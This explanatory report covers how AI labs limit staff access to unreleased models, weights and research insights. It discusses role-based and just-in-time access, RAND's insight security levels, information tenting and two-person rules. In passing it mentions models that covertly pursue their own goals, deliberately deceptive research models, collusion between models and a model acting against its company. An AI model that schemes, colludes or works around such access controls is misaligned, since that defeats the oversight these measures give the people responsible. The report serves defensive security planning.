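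Such functions need careful checking. One that returns a single weight looks harmless, but someone can call it repeatedly until they have every weight. Researchers also keep inventing methods that need functions nobody has checked yet, and each time they must either wait for the security team or request broader access.

Researchers can try many methods on smaller or public models first, but the results may not hold for the strongest one. After studying deliberately misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview's much greater ability significantly limited confidence that the findings would carry over. Testers who see only prompts and answers can also misidentify what causes a model's behaviour, according to an argument by Stephen Casper and others that Hurel and colleagues cite. Some safety researchers will therefore need deep access to the newest model. RAND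 thought the isolated network promising for work that needs the most freedom, but warned that it costs more and is hard to extend to many people.

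## Sorting staff into roles and access tiers

Once a company has listed its models and the forms of access each allows, it has to decide which staff get which access. A lab with 1,000 employees, four models and four forms of access to each would need 16,000 yes-or-no decisions if it considered each person separately, and would have to revisit some of them whenever someone changed jobs. If it sorted staff into five roles, it would need 80 decisions about what each role may do and 1,000 about who belongs in which role.

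### The formal model of roles

The 2004 US standard for role-based access control (RBAC) defines it in terms of users, roles, permissions and sessions, precisely enough for engineers to implement in software. A user is normally a person, but a company can also treat a program as a user. A permission pairs an operation with an object, for example "send prompts" with "the new model", or "copy" with "the new model's weights". Users receive permissions only through their roles.

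Two relations, or lists of pairs, connect users to permissions through roles. The user-assignment relation, UA, contains the pair (u, r) if user u has role r. The permission-assignment relation, PA, contains (p, r) if role r grants permission p. One person can have several roles, and several roles can grant the same permission.

A session is a stretch of work during which a user activates some of the roles that UA gives them. The central rule is:

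*In session s, a user may exercise permission p only if some role r is active in s and (p, r) is in PA.*

Staff therefore get a role's access only in sessions where they have activated that role. Suppose a researcher who also tests models for dangerous abilities logs in to write ordinary code and activates only the researcher role. A coding agent she starts in that session cannot reach the helpful-only model, even though she could reach it herself after activating the tester role. Companies have a practical reason to want this limit, since employees may accidentally run agents with weaker safeguards than the company intends. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions that the company is building controls to prevent this.

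The standard also allows a hierarchy of roles. If "tester" ranks above "engineer", every tester automatically has the engineers' permissions, and the administrator has to list them only once. But a permission added to a low-ranking role passes to every role above it, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Separation-of-duty constraints limit which roles one person can combine. Each constraint names a set of roles and a number n of at least two. A static constraint bars anyone from belonging to n or more roles in the set. A dynamic constraint lets a person belong to them but not activate n or more in the same session. A lab might use a static constraint to separate its testers, who know which dangerous questions a helpful-only model answers well, from the people who can copy its weights. A dynamic constraint would be weaker here, because a person can close one session, open another and still remember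 what they learned in the first.

Anyone who can edit both the assignment of users to roles (UA) and the assignment of permissions to roles (PA) can acquire any permission in the system, so edit access to them needs at least as much protection as the weights. Anthropic used Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent, but did not give it permission to manage access controls.

### Rules for circumstances and expiry dates

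Role-based access control (RBAC) grants the same permissions regardless of circumstances, so a tester has the same access in an airport lounge as in the office. Attribute-based access control decides each request using facts about the user, the model, the action and the circumstances. For example, a rule for a helpful-only model might allow prompts only if the user belongs to the biology testing project, is using a company laptop, is on the protected office network and has stated a purpose that fits the project.

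Attribute-based rules are more exact than roles but harder to audit. With roles, a manager can find out who may use a model by reading two lists, whereas with attributes the answer depends on where people are and what the project records contain that day. Anyone who can edit those records can also grant access, possibly without realising it. Purpose is the least reliable attribute because the system has only what the user typed. Recording it is still useful, since a reviewer can later compare the stated purpose with the prompts.

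With just-in-time access, a user requests a permission when a task requires it, and the permission expires automatically. Suppose 50 testers each need the helpful-only model for five days, four times a year. Standing access would let all 50 accounts reach the model every day, while just-in-time access would let fewer than three reach it on an average day, because each permission is active for only 20 days a year. An intruder who takes over a tester's account will probably find the permission switched off. The intruder can still request it in the tester's name, so the method works best if somebody who knows the tester's assignments has to approve the request.

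### Apollo Research's internal usage policies

None of these mechanisms determines who should have access. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed that a company write an internal usage policy for each highly advanced model it deploys in-house. The policy would grant access on a need-to-know basis, listing which employees and AI systems may use the model, for which tasks and under what conditions.

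The company would first define the test results that trigger restrictions. Before staff received a new model, an internal deployment team would test it, above all for signs that it covertly pursues goals of its own, and report the results to an oversight board. The board would decide whether to deploy the model internally. If it approved deployment, it would write the usage policy, with narrower access for more capable models.

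The policy would have at least two tiers. Selected staff with security clearance, such as those in security research, would have full access. Others, such as those in product and sales, would have limited access or none. Staff might have to complete training before getting access, and would accept terms of use much as customers do. The board could review usage daily and audit permissions after a near miss, and software could lock out accounts that broke the policy.

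A lab could set a maximum number of users before each internal deployment. US chemical regulation offers a precedent. A manufacturer that wants to test-market a new substance without the usual notice must tell the Environmental Protection Agency the maximum number of people who may receive it, the maximum number who may be exposed to it and how long the test will last. Stix and colleagues name this rule as an inspiration. An auditor could check a user limit far more easily than a claim that everyone with access needs it.

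Stix and colleagues also quote a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Rohin Shah and others, which recommends limiting access to "vetted user groups and use cases". Limiting use cases matters because a vetted tester can still use a model for the wrong purpose. Anthropic applied both limits, at least informally, to its helpful-only models in February 2026. It used the models for safety testing and related work, but generally not in its coding tool or for ordinary advice tasks.

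The proposal draws on other industries rather than trials in AI companies, and the board would be hard to run. Outside experts have fewer conflicts of interest than managers who want faster research, but they would depend on those managers to learn who needs what. Daily reviews would also require full-time staff. A board has little authority if someone can dismiss or overrule it, as Stix and colleagues illustrate with the fate of OpenAI's previous board.

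Narrowing access as models improve also conflicts with how companies use them. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model, and Anthropic reported using it widely in research, model training, security and safeguards work. A strict need-to-know policy would probably have denied it to many of those users. Anthropic could defend this wide use by pointing out that most of them had no access to the weights, a distinction that Apollo's "full access" tier does not make.

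*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* offers a more useful division of access, recommending that companies report the criteria for API use, fine-tuning and access to weights, and roughly how many people have each. The weights category includes retired models that are still highly capable, which a company may easily forget once nobody uses them. The paper also recommends a separate count of people who can use versions with reduced safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) would add the seniority of the people with access. Reporting seniority could reveal a common departure from need-to-know, in which executives have broad permissions because of their rank but rarely use them.

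### Stronger security for riskier internal models

A lab with dozens of model versions cannot write a careful policy for each one, so it needs a way to group them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Theo Bearman's May 2026 essay in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy newsletter *The Attack Surface*, proposes a "differential security" framework that compares each internal model with the company's leading public model. An internal model that poses more risk than the public one would get stronger security by default, at least roughly RAND's SL4, the level meant to defend against leading state hackers.

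An automated process would first sort every internal model, including small research variants, to find those that need full testing. The risk assessment would then cover what the model can do, which internal systems it can reach, what a thief could do with it, and what harm would follow if an attacker tampered with it or the model itself acted against the company. It would also consider what could happen if somebody removed the model's safeguards or gave it more access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* accepts that companies may use AI for the sorting, but warns about collusion between models.

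The framework covers how well a company protects a model, not which employees may use it, but the same groups can serve both purposes. If every version carries a risk label, an administrator can attach permissions to the labels instead of the versions. An unassessed version should start with the strictest label, following the principle of denying access by default.

Under a purely relative standard, a company could loosen the requirements for its internal models by releasing a more dangerous public one. Bearman presents the framework as a minimum, and adding a fixed capability threshold would close this loophole. A threshold alone would also miss some risky models. OpenAI's safety framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached its "Critical" capability level, or that OpenAI expects to reach it. Bearman points out that a model can fall short of this level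 and still be riskier than anything the company sells, and that a small research variant may never undergo the tests that would classify it as "Critical".

### A hypothetical lab of 1,000 people

Suppose a lab has a public model, an unreleased model with its usual safeguards, a helpful-only version of the unreleased model, and a deliberately deceptive model that researchers study. In the table, "use" means sending prompts through mediated access, and "on request" means the permission needs approval and expires.

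| Role | People | Public model | New model | Helpful-only version | Deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business staff | 400 | Use | None | None | None |
| Engineers | 350 | Use | Use | None | None |
| Researchers | 180 | Use, fine-tune | Use, fine-tune | None | Use; run code on request |
| Testers | 50 | Use | Use | Use on request | None |
| Weight custodians | 20 | Use; copy on request | Use; copy on request | Copy on request | Copy on request |

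In this lab, 600 people can use the new model, 50 can request the helpful-only version and 20 can request a copy of the weights. If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise is about 45% among the 600, 5% among the 50 and 2% among the 20. The table can understate how many people could obtain a model without refusals. The 180 researchers can fine-tune the new model, and unless the service screens their training examples, they could remove its refusals, which would bring the total to at least 230.

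Maria, one of the testers, has to test whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon. She logs in on Monday with her company laptop and hardware key. At first she can use only the public model and the safeguarded version of the new one. She requests five days of access to the helpful-only version and gives the biology project as the reason.

The service finds Maria among the testers in UA and confirms in PA that testers may request this model. It then checks her attributes. The project records list her on the biology project, her training is up to date, and she is on the protected office network. The request goes to the project's lead, who knows she has this work to do and approves the request. (The lead's own requests go to someone else.) The permission lasts until Friday evening, and Maria can use it in any session where her tester role is active.

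The service logs Maria's prompts under the project's name, and classifiers flag dangerous material without blocking it. On Wednesday, she wants to fine-tune the model on virology papers to see whether it becomes more dangerous. The service blocks the request because the tester role does not include permission to fine-tune, and the lead's approval cannot change this.

On Thursday she moves to another project. The service rejects her prompts as soon as someone updates the project records. If the update takes a week, her access still ends on Friday, when her permission expires.

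### Where the roles break down

Maria's request on Wednesday was reasonable, but nobody in the lab could have carried it out, because testers cannot fine-tune and researchers have no access to the helpful-only version. The quickest solution is to create a role for testers who fine-tune. But if the lab adds a role for every unusual request, after a few years it will have more roles than anyone can review, a problem administrators call role explosion. A separate role for every combination of five jobs, 12 projects, three offices and two types of device would give the lab 360 roles for 1,000 people, or fewer than three people per role.

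Attributes prevent much of this growth. The lab can keep its five roles and check the project, office and device separately, which leaves 22 values to maintain instead of 360 roles. New models cause a similar problem. With four forms of access and five roles, each new version requires 20 decisions, so a lab that produces 50 versions a year would have to make 1,000. Risk labels reduce this to one decision per version, the choice of label.

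Companies can also make the opposite mistake of having too few roles. The title "researcher" covers people who do very different work. In the hypothetical lab, perhaps 15 of the 180 researchers study the inside of models and regularly need to run code beside the weights of the new model. If an administrator adds that permission to the researcher role, 12 times as many people receive it as need it, and the yearly chance that at least one holder is compromised rises from 1.5% to 16%. Splitting the role would solve the problem. If those researchers needed the permission only occasionally, granting it just in time would solve the problem without adding a role.

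People who work on several projects are harder to assign to roles. An engineer on three projects has three sets of roles, and the combination may allow something that no single project lead would have approved. Sessions help only if people switch roles as they switch tasks, and a busy engineer will be tempted to activate every role in the morning and leave them all on. Software can discourage this by making the riskiest roles time out after an hour. When people change projects, their old permissions also tend to build up unless someone removes them.

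Separation of duties can also be difficult for small teams. If only two people understand how to set up a helpful-only model, and one of them is also a weight custodian, a static constraint forces the lab to do without that person in one of the two roles. The lab may make an exception instead. A recorded exception with an expiry date does less damage than a shared account, which would allow the same work but hide who did it.

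### How access widens after training

Access to an unreleased model usually widens during its first weeks or months. Formally, the lab adds permissions for the new model to one role after another. The hypothetical lab could begin with its 50 testers, then add the researchers, and finally the engineers and custodians. If something went wrong, it could remove a few role-permission pairs from PA, which is much quicker than revoking access for 600 people one by one.

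A slow start limits the damage a badly behaved model can do, but it also delays the discovery of rare faults. Suppose the model does something alarming once in 10,000 conversations, and each user has 50 conversations a day. The 50 testers would have about a 22% chance of seeing this on the first day, compared with about 95% if all 600 users had access. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview had the same limitation.

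In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that risk was low, assuming that any new model in wide use, even if only by staff, had first undergone an alignment audit, a set of tests for dangerous goals and behaviour. It accepted small-scale use before the audit if someone oversaw or monitored any action with real-world effects. It warned that its conclusion might no longer hold if it deployed a new model for sensitive work and fewer than 25 technical staff had a meaningful view of the model's behaviour. A lab that restricts access to a handful of people should therefore let others read the logs.

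Anthropic also had to decide when an altered model counts as new. It exempted updates that used less than 5% of the computing power of the original fine-tuning, if it had good reason to expect no substantial change in behaviour. A lab could apply the same rule to permissions, so that existing users would keep access after a minor update, while a larger update would go back to the testers. The threshold would not be safe for deliberate changes such as removing refusals, which may take very little computing power.

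Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's former safety goals, includes one from February that allowed temporary internal deployment before an audit was complete. Under that goal, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who has the final say on Anthropic's risk assessments, "can (and usually will)" approve such deployment. The company then had to finish the audit and seek a second approval "within a reasonable period of time", and it promised to examine these decisions in its risk reports. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October 2026 while it reconsidered which alignment goals were most effective, so the archive does not show whether the practice continues.

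Stix and colleagues would have required the tests before any internal access. Anthropic's rule was more practical, since staff use of a model also produces evidence for the audit. But the rule left "reasonable period" undefined, and a temporary permission without an end date can easily become standing access. The company could have kept the flexibility by giving each early deployment an expiry date, after which only testers could use the model until the officer approved it again.

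Some models may never get past the early stage. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, describes an internal model broadly similar to Mythos Preview that the company did not expect to deploy widely, even among its own staff.

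## Limiting who knows about unreleased models and their methods

When Maria, the tester in the hypothetical lab, moved to another project, her permission to use the helpful-only model expired by Friday evening at the latest, but she could still remember which dangerous questions it had answered well. A company can't take back knowledge the way it can take back a permission, so it has to limit who learns something before sharing it.

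Permission to use a model and knowledge of how it was made don't always go together. An engineer can use an unreleased model every day without knowing how the company trained it, while the researcher who invented the training method may not have permission to run the finished model. A company may want to keep secret how it made a model, what the model can do, or that it exists at all. Even learning that a certain kind of model works helps competitors decide which experiments to fund.

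### Why methods are harder to protect than weights

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) adapted RAND's earlier work on model weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. A thief can run a model immediately from its stolen weights, whereas a stolen method takes chips, data and engineers to use but can be applied to every later model. Such methods matter because, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

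Outbound data limits work well for weights but do little to protect methods. A cap of 400 KB an hour would stretch the transfer of a 1 TB model to 285 years, but a page of notes (about 3 KB) would take less than half a minute, and a training program of 50,000 lines (about 2 MB) would take five hours. A researcher could also memorise the page. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, is so compact that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

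A company can worry less about what a former employee knows as that knowledge goes out of date, but it cannot choose how long this takes. Some insights give a company an advantage for only a few weeks before others discover them, and some for years.

The study draws on 20 experts, who either attended a workshop in May 2025 or answered its questions separately. It lists 44 ways to obtain insights, six of which were not on the list for weights. They include drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning from former employees. The workshop participants consistently gave human threats like these the highest priority. The list also includes eavesdropping, and the recorder that OpenAI staff found in a conference room is a crude example. Only one of the 20 had a background in AI research, so the panel was probably better at judging threats than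 how much secrecy AI research can tolerate.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues organised their framework around compartmentalisation because a company cannot lock all its insights in one place. The company divides its sensitive knowledge into compartments and gives people access only to those their work requires. An intruder who gets into one compartment obtains only part of what the company knows, and fewer employees know everything. Each company chooses its own boundaries. It might separate new architectures from methods of preparing training data, or current abilities from plans for future research.

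### From need-to-know to separate buildings

The framework has five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), aimed at the same five classes of attacker as RAND's scale for weights. Each level adds to the one below. A company can choose a different level for each asset, for instance level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who selects training data. Another team has invented a training recipe that saves a lot of computing power, and she needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data. With no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. The table shows what happens at each level.

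| Level | Main limits on knowledge | How Dr Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Secure logins and encrypted messages, but no compartments | She reads the full recipe in the other team's files |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Compartments with codewords, access lists and their own confidentiality agreements | A member of the other compartment writes a summary without the techniques, and the system logs the transfer |
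| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden marker that identifies her |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings and staff for the most sensitive compartments | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so administrators pass on her request and two people hand over the summary on a portable drive |

From ISL2 onwards, Dr Chen never sees the recipe. She can work without it as long as she asks the right question, but she can no longer spot a mistake in it.

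Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels to cause little disruption. Research starts to suffer noticeably at ISL3, where staff cannot use their own devices for AI research or plug in portable drives, and the company controls copying and screenshots. At ISL4, staff also need approval for foreign travel, and must report relationships that could expose them to pressure and submit papers for review before publication. Security staff check employees as they leave the secure area. At ISL5, nobody may work on the insights remotely, and some staff may have to live on or next to the site.

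People in the most sensitive ISL5 compartments also cannot belong to a second one. This restriction is particularly hard to apply in AI research, which often combines insights from several areas. The Manhattan Project divided knowledge between teams, but its staff could not have done the same work at a rival company.

The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered soundproof rooms and shielded buildings essential against hostile states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Neither side disputed that strong security is expensive, but the study did not measure the cost. It can therefore help a company understand what each level involves, but not decide whether to adopt it.

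ISL4 calls for networks with no outside connection. In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to test how much this isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

A company's own models can leak information between its compartments. A coding assistant with broad access to the company's code may reveal a secret to someone not authorized to see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore want companies, from ISL2 upward, to control whether insights enter a model's training data. Otherwise, someone allowed to chat with an unreleased model could learn from it how the company made it.

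### Information tenting at OpenAI

OpenAI was limiting knowledge in this way before RAND's study appeared. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed people close to the company, that OpenAI had tightened its internal security. Gülen's *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (2025), which relays that report, describes "information tenting" policies that restrict employees' access to sensitive algorithms and new products. For example, OpenAI limited work on o1, a reasoning model released in 2024, to designated team members during development. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that the company vetted staff more thoroughly.

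Both accounts link the tighter security to DeepSeek, which released a competing model in January 2025 and was accused of distillation by OpenAI. Tenting is a poor defence against distillation, because someone copying a model needs only its answers and can get them as a customer. It makes more sense against employees who talk too freely or leave for a competitor. OpenAI had finished developing o1 before DeepSeek released its model, so at least some tenting predated that release.

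Restricting information to a designated team resembles the need-to-know sharing of ISL2. To reach ISL3, OpenAI would also need software that enforces the team's boundary and records what information crosses it.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

Tenting protected the way OpenAI built a model, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also kept secret something their unreleased models had helped to discover. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public. Both companies had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The statement did not specify how many employees still had access.

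For months, the companies had kept even the existence of the findings secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they had been discussing the matter privately with the US government since the summer. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

The search for weaknesses was meant to give defenders time to act, and organisations are unlikely to replace their encryption quickly unless they know there is a reason. The companies and the government therefore disclosed that the weaknesses existed but kept the method secret. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the centre's chief technical officer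 confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, so outsiders did not have to rely only on the companies' word.

Restricting the findings would achieve little if any employee could ask the same model to find them again. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore also strengthening the safeguards on their internal models so that the models don't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards protect the secret only inside the two companies. The companies found the weaknesses independently, so a third developer, which now knows that they exist, may find them too.

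The government may soon decide who can see such work. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that the NSA is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and wants to see significant findings first. It was unclear whether the proposals would become formal rules. The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. However, VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied, and the joint statement did not mention a pause.

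OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expected the effort to fail because foreign companies would continue the research.

A clearance requirement would resemble one of RAND's ISL5 measures, which limits certain insights to people cleared by a single country. AI companies employ many foreign experts, and one of Reuters's sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work. The rule could stop them from opening their files or continuing the work, but they would still know what they had discovered.

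### Fewer people who could report misuse

Limiting who knows about a model helps prevent leaks, but it also reduces the number of people who could notice someone misusing it. Suppose each person who can see how a team uses a model has an independent 5% chance of noticing and reporting a given abuse. With 50 such people, the chance of at least one report is 92%. With five, it is 23%. These figures are only illustrative, and the formula is the same as the one for compromised accounts.

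The formula may understate the loss. A leader who chooses the five can choose loyal people, and in such a small group it is easy to guess who complained. Compartments also split up the evidence, so one employee may see an unexplained computing bill and another odd training data without either learning what the other has seen. This matters most if the abuse comes from the top, as Stix and colleagues feared it might, because senior managers can decide who belongs to each compartment. Anthropic's threshold of 25 technical staff with a meaningful view of a new model's behaviour addresses a related problem.

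One remedy is a reporting channel that bypasses the manager in charge of the secret project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection in ISL2, the level at which need-to-know sharing begins. The channel needs someone who is allowed to examine the evidence, and each compartment's confidentiality agreement should state that using the channel does not breach it. The channel only helps if somebody has seen the abuse. ISL4 makes this more likely by requiring people in powerful roles to take holidays and rotate their duties. A colleague who takes over for two weeks may notice something wrong without permanently joining the group.

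The board can also help, since directors can question executives and, if necessary, dismiss them. But directors cannot ask about a project they do not know exists. They could receive a list of every compartment, with its purpose and number of members, without learning the methods used inside.

A company can also share safety documents with ordinary staff without revealing its methods. Anthropic publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* of its goals for security and other protections, with some passages removed to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. It gives the full version to its board, the trust that helps choose the board, and all full-time employees. An engineer who knows what the company has promised can notice when a team breaks the promise, even without knowing how that team trains its models. However, because the roadmap is a list of goals, employees can't learn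 from it who has used a helpful-only model or for what purpose.

Sharing the full version so widely makes it easier to steal, because each extra reader has an account that an attacker could take over. A company should therefore assume that a determined attacker will eventually read anything it sends to everyone, and leave out details that would be dangerous if leaked.

When fewer people know about a project, fewer can notice misconduct, and software can make up for some of that loss. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people and by models. Such a system can monitor a team of five as closely as a team of 500, but it is little use if the team's leader controls the records or receives the alerts. The alerts should go to someone outside the project. Anthropic has committed to bringing in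 independent evaluators with deeper access than outside testers usually get, and they could receive the alerts if managers cannot keep them out of the most secret compartments.

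## Requiring two people for the most sensitive actions

When a company shares a secret project with only five people, it excludes most of the colleagues who might have noticed misuse. It can recover some of that protection with a two-person rule, which requires a second authorised person to approve each of the project's most dangerous actions before it takes effect. An intruder who takes over one account can then do less with it, and a malicious employee needs an accomplice or a careless colleague.

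### One request, from reason to expiry

Suppose Daniel, one of the 20 weight custodians in the hypothetical lab, has to copy the new model to a data centre that opens on Monday. His role lets him request a copy but not make one alone. In his request, he names the model version, the destination and the number of copies, and gives the data centre's opening as the reason. The request has to be this narrow because the approver can judge only what it contains. If he requested "access to the weights for two hours" instead, approval would let him do the same job but would also give him the access he needed to steal the weights.

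The software then picks an approver. She should be outside Daniel's chain of managers and know enough about data centres to recognise a false reason. She logs in on her own laptop with her own hardware key, so an intruder who controls Daniel's laptop can't approve the request in her name. If the reason looks odd, she can check the construction schedule or phone Daniel.

Once she approves, the storage system issues a temporary credential that works only for this copy and expires on Monday evening. If the copy fails, Daniel has to ask again. His account can't copy the files without the credential. If it could, and the approval were only a form he had promised to fill in first, the rule would restrain only honest custodians. A separate system records both names, the reason, the time and what Daniel did, and neither of them can edit the record.

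A storage fault might threaten the only complete copy of a model at three in the morning, when no approver can be reached. Many hospitals handle a similar problem by letting a doctor "break the glass", which means opening a patient's record without the usual permission and justifying it afterwards. The lab could let one custodian act alone for an hour, provided the system immediately alerts the security team and someone outside the custodian's team reviews the session the next day.

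Very few actions need such an override. Moving weights to a new site, for example, can wait until morning. Actions that reduce danger, such as shutting down a model or revoking an account, should not need a second person. The lab might therefore require two people to turn logging off but only one to turn it back on.

### Approval, joint presence and code review

Daniel's approver authorises the copy from her own desk without watching him make it. Under a joint-presence rule, she would sit beside him until he finished. This takes much more of her time, but it suits work that nobody can describe precisely in advance. A researcher who runs experimental code beside the weights can truthfully give "debugging" as the reason and then do almost anything. A colleague at the same screen has some chance of noticing misuse if she understands the code.

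In code review, a second engineer reads a change to a program before it is used. This helps against tampering because the reviewer sees the exact code that will run, including any line that switches off a log or alters the training data. In May 2025, Anthropic reported its code review separately from its two-party control. For code related to model weights and security, it required cryptographic signatures and extra reviews of some changes, and it made specific teams the owners of the critical parts. It also used Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files.

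Code review can't replace approval of individual actions, because a program that has passed review can run many times. If two engineers sign off on a script that copies weights every night, nobody has to approve each copy. Approval also depends on code review, because an engineer who can change the approval software without review can remove the approval requirement.

### From bank vaults to the NSA

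Banks have long split a vault's keys or combination between two employees, a practice called dual control. Armed forces apply the same idea to nuclear weapons. "We've had a two-man rule ever since we had nuclear weapons," said Dale Meyerrose, an expert quoted in Big Think's *Pity The Honest System Administrator*. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) also cites multi-party review in manufacturing, food production, medical devices and financial technology.

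The best-documented attempt to impose such a rule on computer staff followed the leak by Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA) who took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, promised a "two-man rule" and told Congress that about 1,000 system administrators had authority similar to Snowden's in parts of the network. Most of them were contractors, according to The Washington Times (2013).

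Press accounts described the rule differently. Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) quotes a report that the agency would require a second check on each attempt to reach sensitive information. Sampson, in *This is how the NSA plans to stop the next PRISM leak*, described a rule for copying data to portable devices, similar to one the military had adopted after the WikiLeaks disclosures. In the account Schneier quotes in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, administrators work with key information only while another administrator is present, and two-person teams enter locked server rooms. An agency could do all of this at once, but having two people present takes far more staff time than having a second person click to approve, and Alexander said he had some 15,000 sites to fix.

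Schneier, a security specialist, thought the agency was acting only after the damage had been done. He recalled the earlier case of John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who sold encryption secrets.

In June 2015, the NSA told two congressional committees that it had completed 34 of the 40 security measures it had begun after the leak. The Department of Defense Inspector General then audited seven higher-risk measures and reported in August 2016 that the agency had effectively implemented only two. It had partly implemented two more, including two-person access to data centres and machine rooms. At three of the four sites they visited, the auditors found server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked. Two-person access to a server room adds little protection if either person can then open any machine inside without the other noticing.

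The NSA also failed to reduce the number of people with privileged access, or the number allowed to move data on portable media. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) summarised the audit as showing that the agency still had not fully protected itself against another leak like Snowden's. In March 2018, according to Sophos, the NSA's inspector general still listed two-person access among the measures the agency had not properly implemented.

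The auditors measured whether the NSA had installed its controls, so their findings don't show whether the two-person rule ever stopped a theft. But they found that the rule, announced in 2013, still wasn't working properly nearly five years later, even though the agency had a strong motive and a large budget. A frontier lab has an easier job because it has far fewer sites and can build the rule into the software that holds the weights, though it also has less experience guarding secrets.

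### Which actions need a second person

A lab can't require a second person's approval for every action. If each of the 600 people allowed to use the new model has 50 conversations a day, reviewers would have to approve 30,000 conversations a day. The rule works best for rare actions that could do serious and lasting harm and that a second person can judge. Four kinds of action clearly qualify.

| Action | What one person could do alone | What the approver should check |
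|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Run the model elsewhere, without safeguards or logs | The destination, and whether the job needs a full copy |
| Turning off safeguards or logging | Misuse the model without anyone stopping or tracing it | Which accounts it affects, for how long, and what other record remains |
| Using a helpful-only version for dangerous topics | Get detailed help with a weapon | Whether the person's assignment covers the topic |
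| Changing the access rules | Grant themselves any permission in the system | Who gains what, including through higher roles that inherit it |

Changes to the access rules need the strictest controls because they can unlock the other three actions. For the helpful-only model, the lab can approve access for a project and a set period instead of approving each prompt, as Maria's project lead did when he gave her five days. If 50 testers each make four requests a year, the lab has 200 approvals to handle, or less than one per working day.

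In 2023, Anthropic argued for a two-person rule covering every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model. Nobody would have persistent access to the critical environments, and anyone who needed to enter one would ask a co-worker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic said it was implementing two-party controls and that even new labs without a large company's resources could do so.

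The system Anthropic disclosed in May 2025 was narrower, covering only access to model weights. The requester had to log in with a physical security key, and software enforced the second person's approval. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes this as an established practice at other security-conscious organisations. Anthropic expected it to make monitoring easier, since temporary permissions leave fewer opportunities for an attack and so less to watch. It also required its outside partners to have, among other measures, multi-party code review and approval controls for model deployments. Without these, a thief could bypass Anthropic's approvers by targeting a company that hosts the model.

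By February 2026, the rule covered weights "and other sensitive resources", which Anthropic did not publicly name. Anthropic has therefore clearly disclosed a two-person rule for only one of the four actions in the table, access to weights. Outsiders can't tell whether one of its employees could turn off a log without a second person's approval. Anthropic also hasn't published how many requests its approvers refuse, which would be the most useful figure for judging whether the rule works.

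### The chance of two compromised people

The earlier formula gave the chance that at least one of N people with a permission becomes compromised in a year. A two-person rule should fail less often, because an attacker who gets no help from an honest employee needs two of them. To find the chance of at least two, subtract from 1 the chance that nobody is compromised and the chance that exactly one person is:

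*P(at least two) = 1 − (1 − p)^N − Np(1 − p)^(N − 1)*

The last term multiplies the N choices of person by the chance p that this person is compromised and the chance (1 − p)^(N − 1) that no one else is. The table uses the same illustrative p of 0.1%.

| People with the permission | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.0045% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

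Requiring two people instead of one lowers the risk by a factor of about 41 in a group of 50, but only about 2.4 in a group of 1,000. The two-person rule is therefore most useful to a company that has already cut the number of people with access, and is a poor substitute for doing so. The NSA announced a two-person rule for 1,000 administrators and then failed to reduce the number of privileged users.

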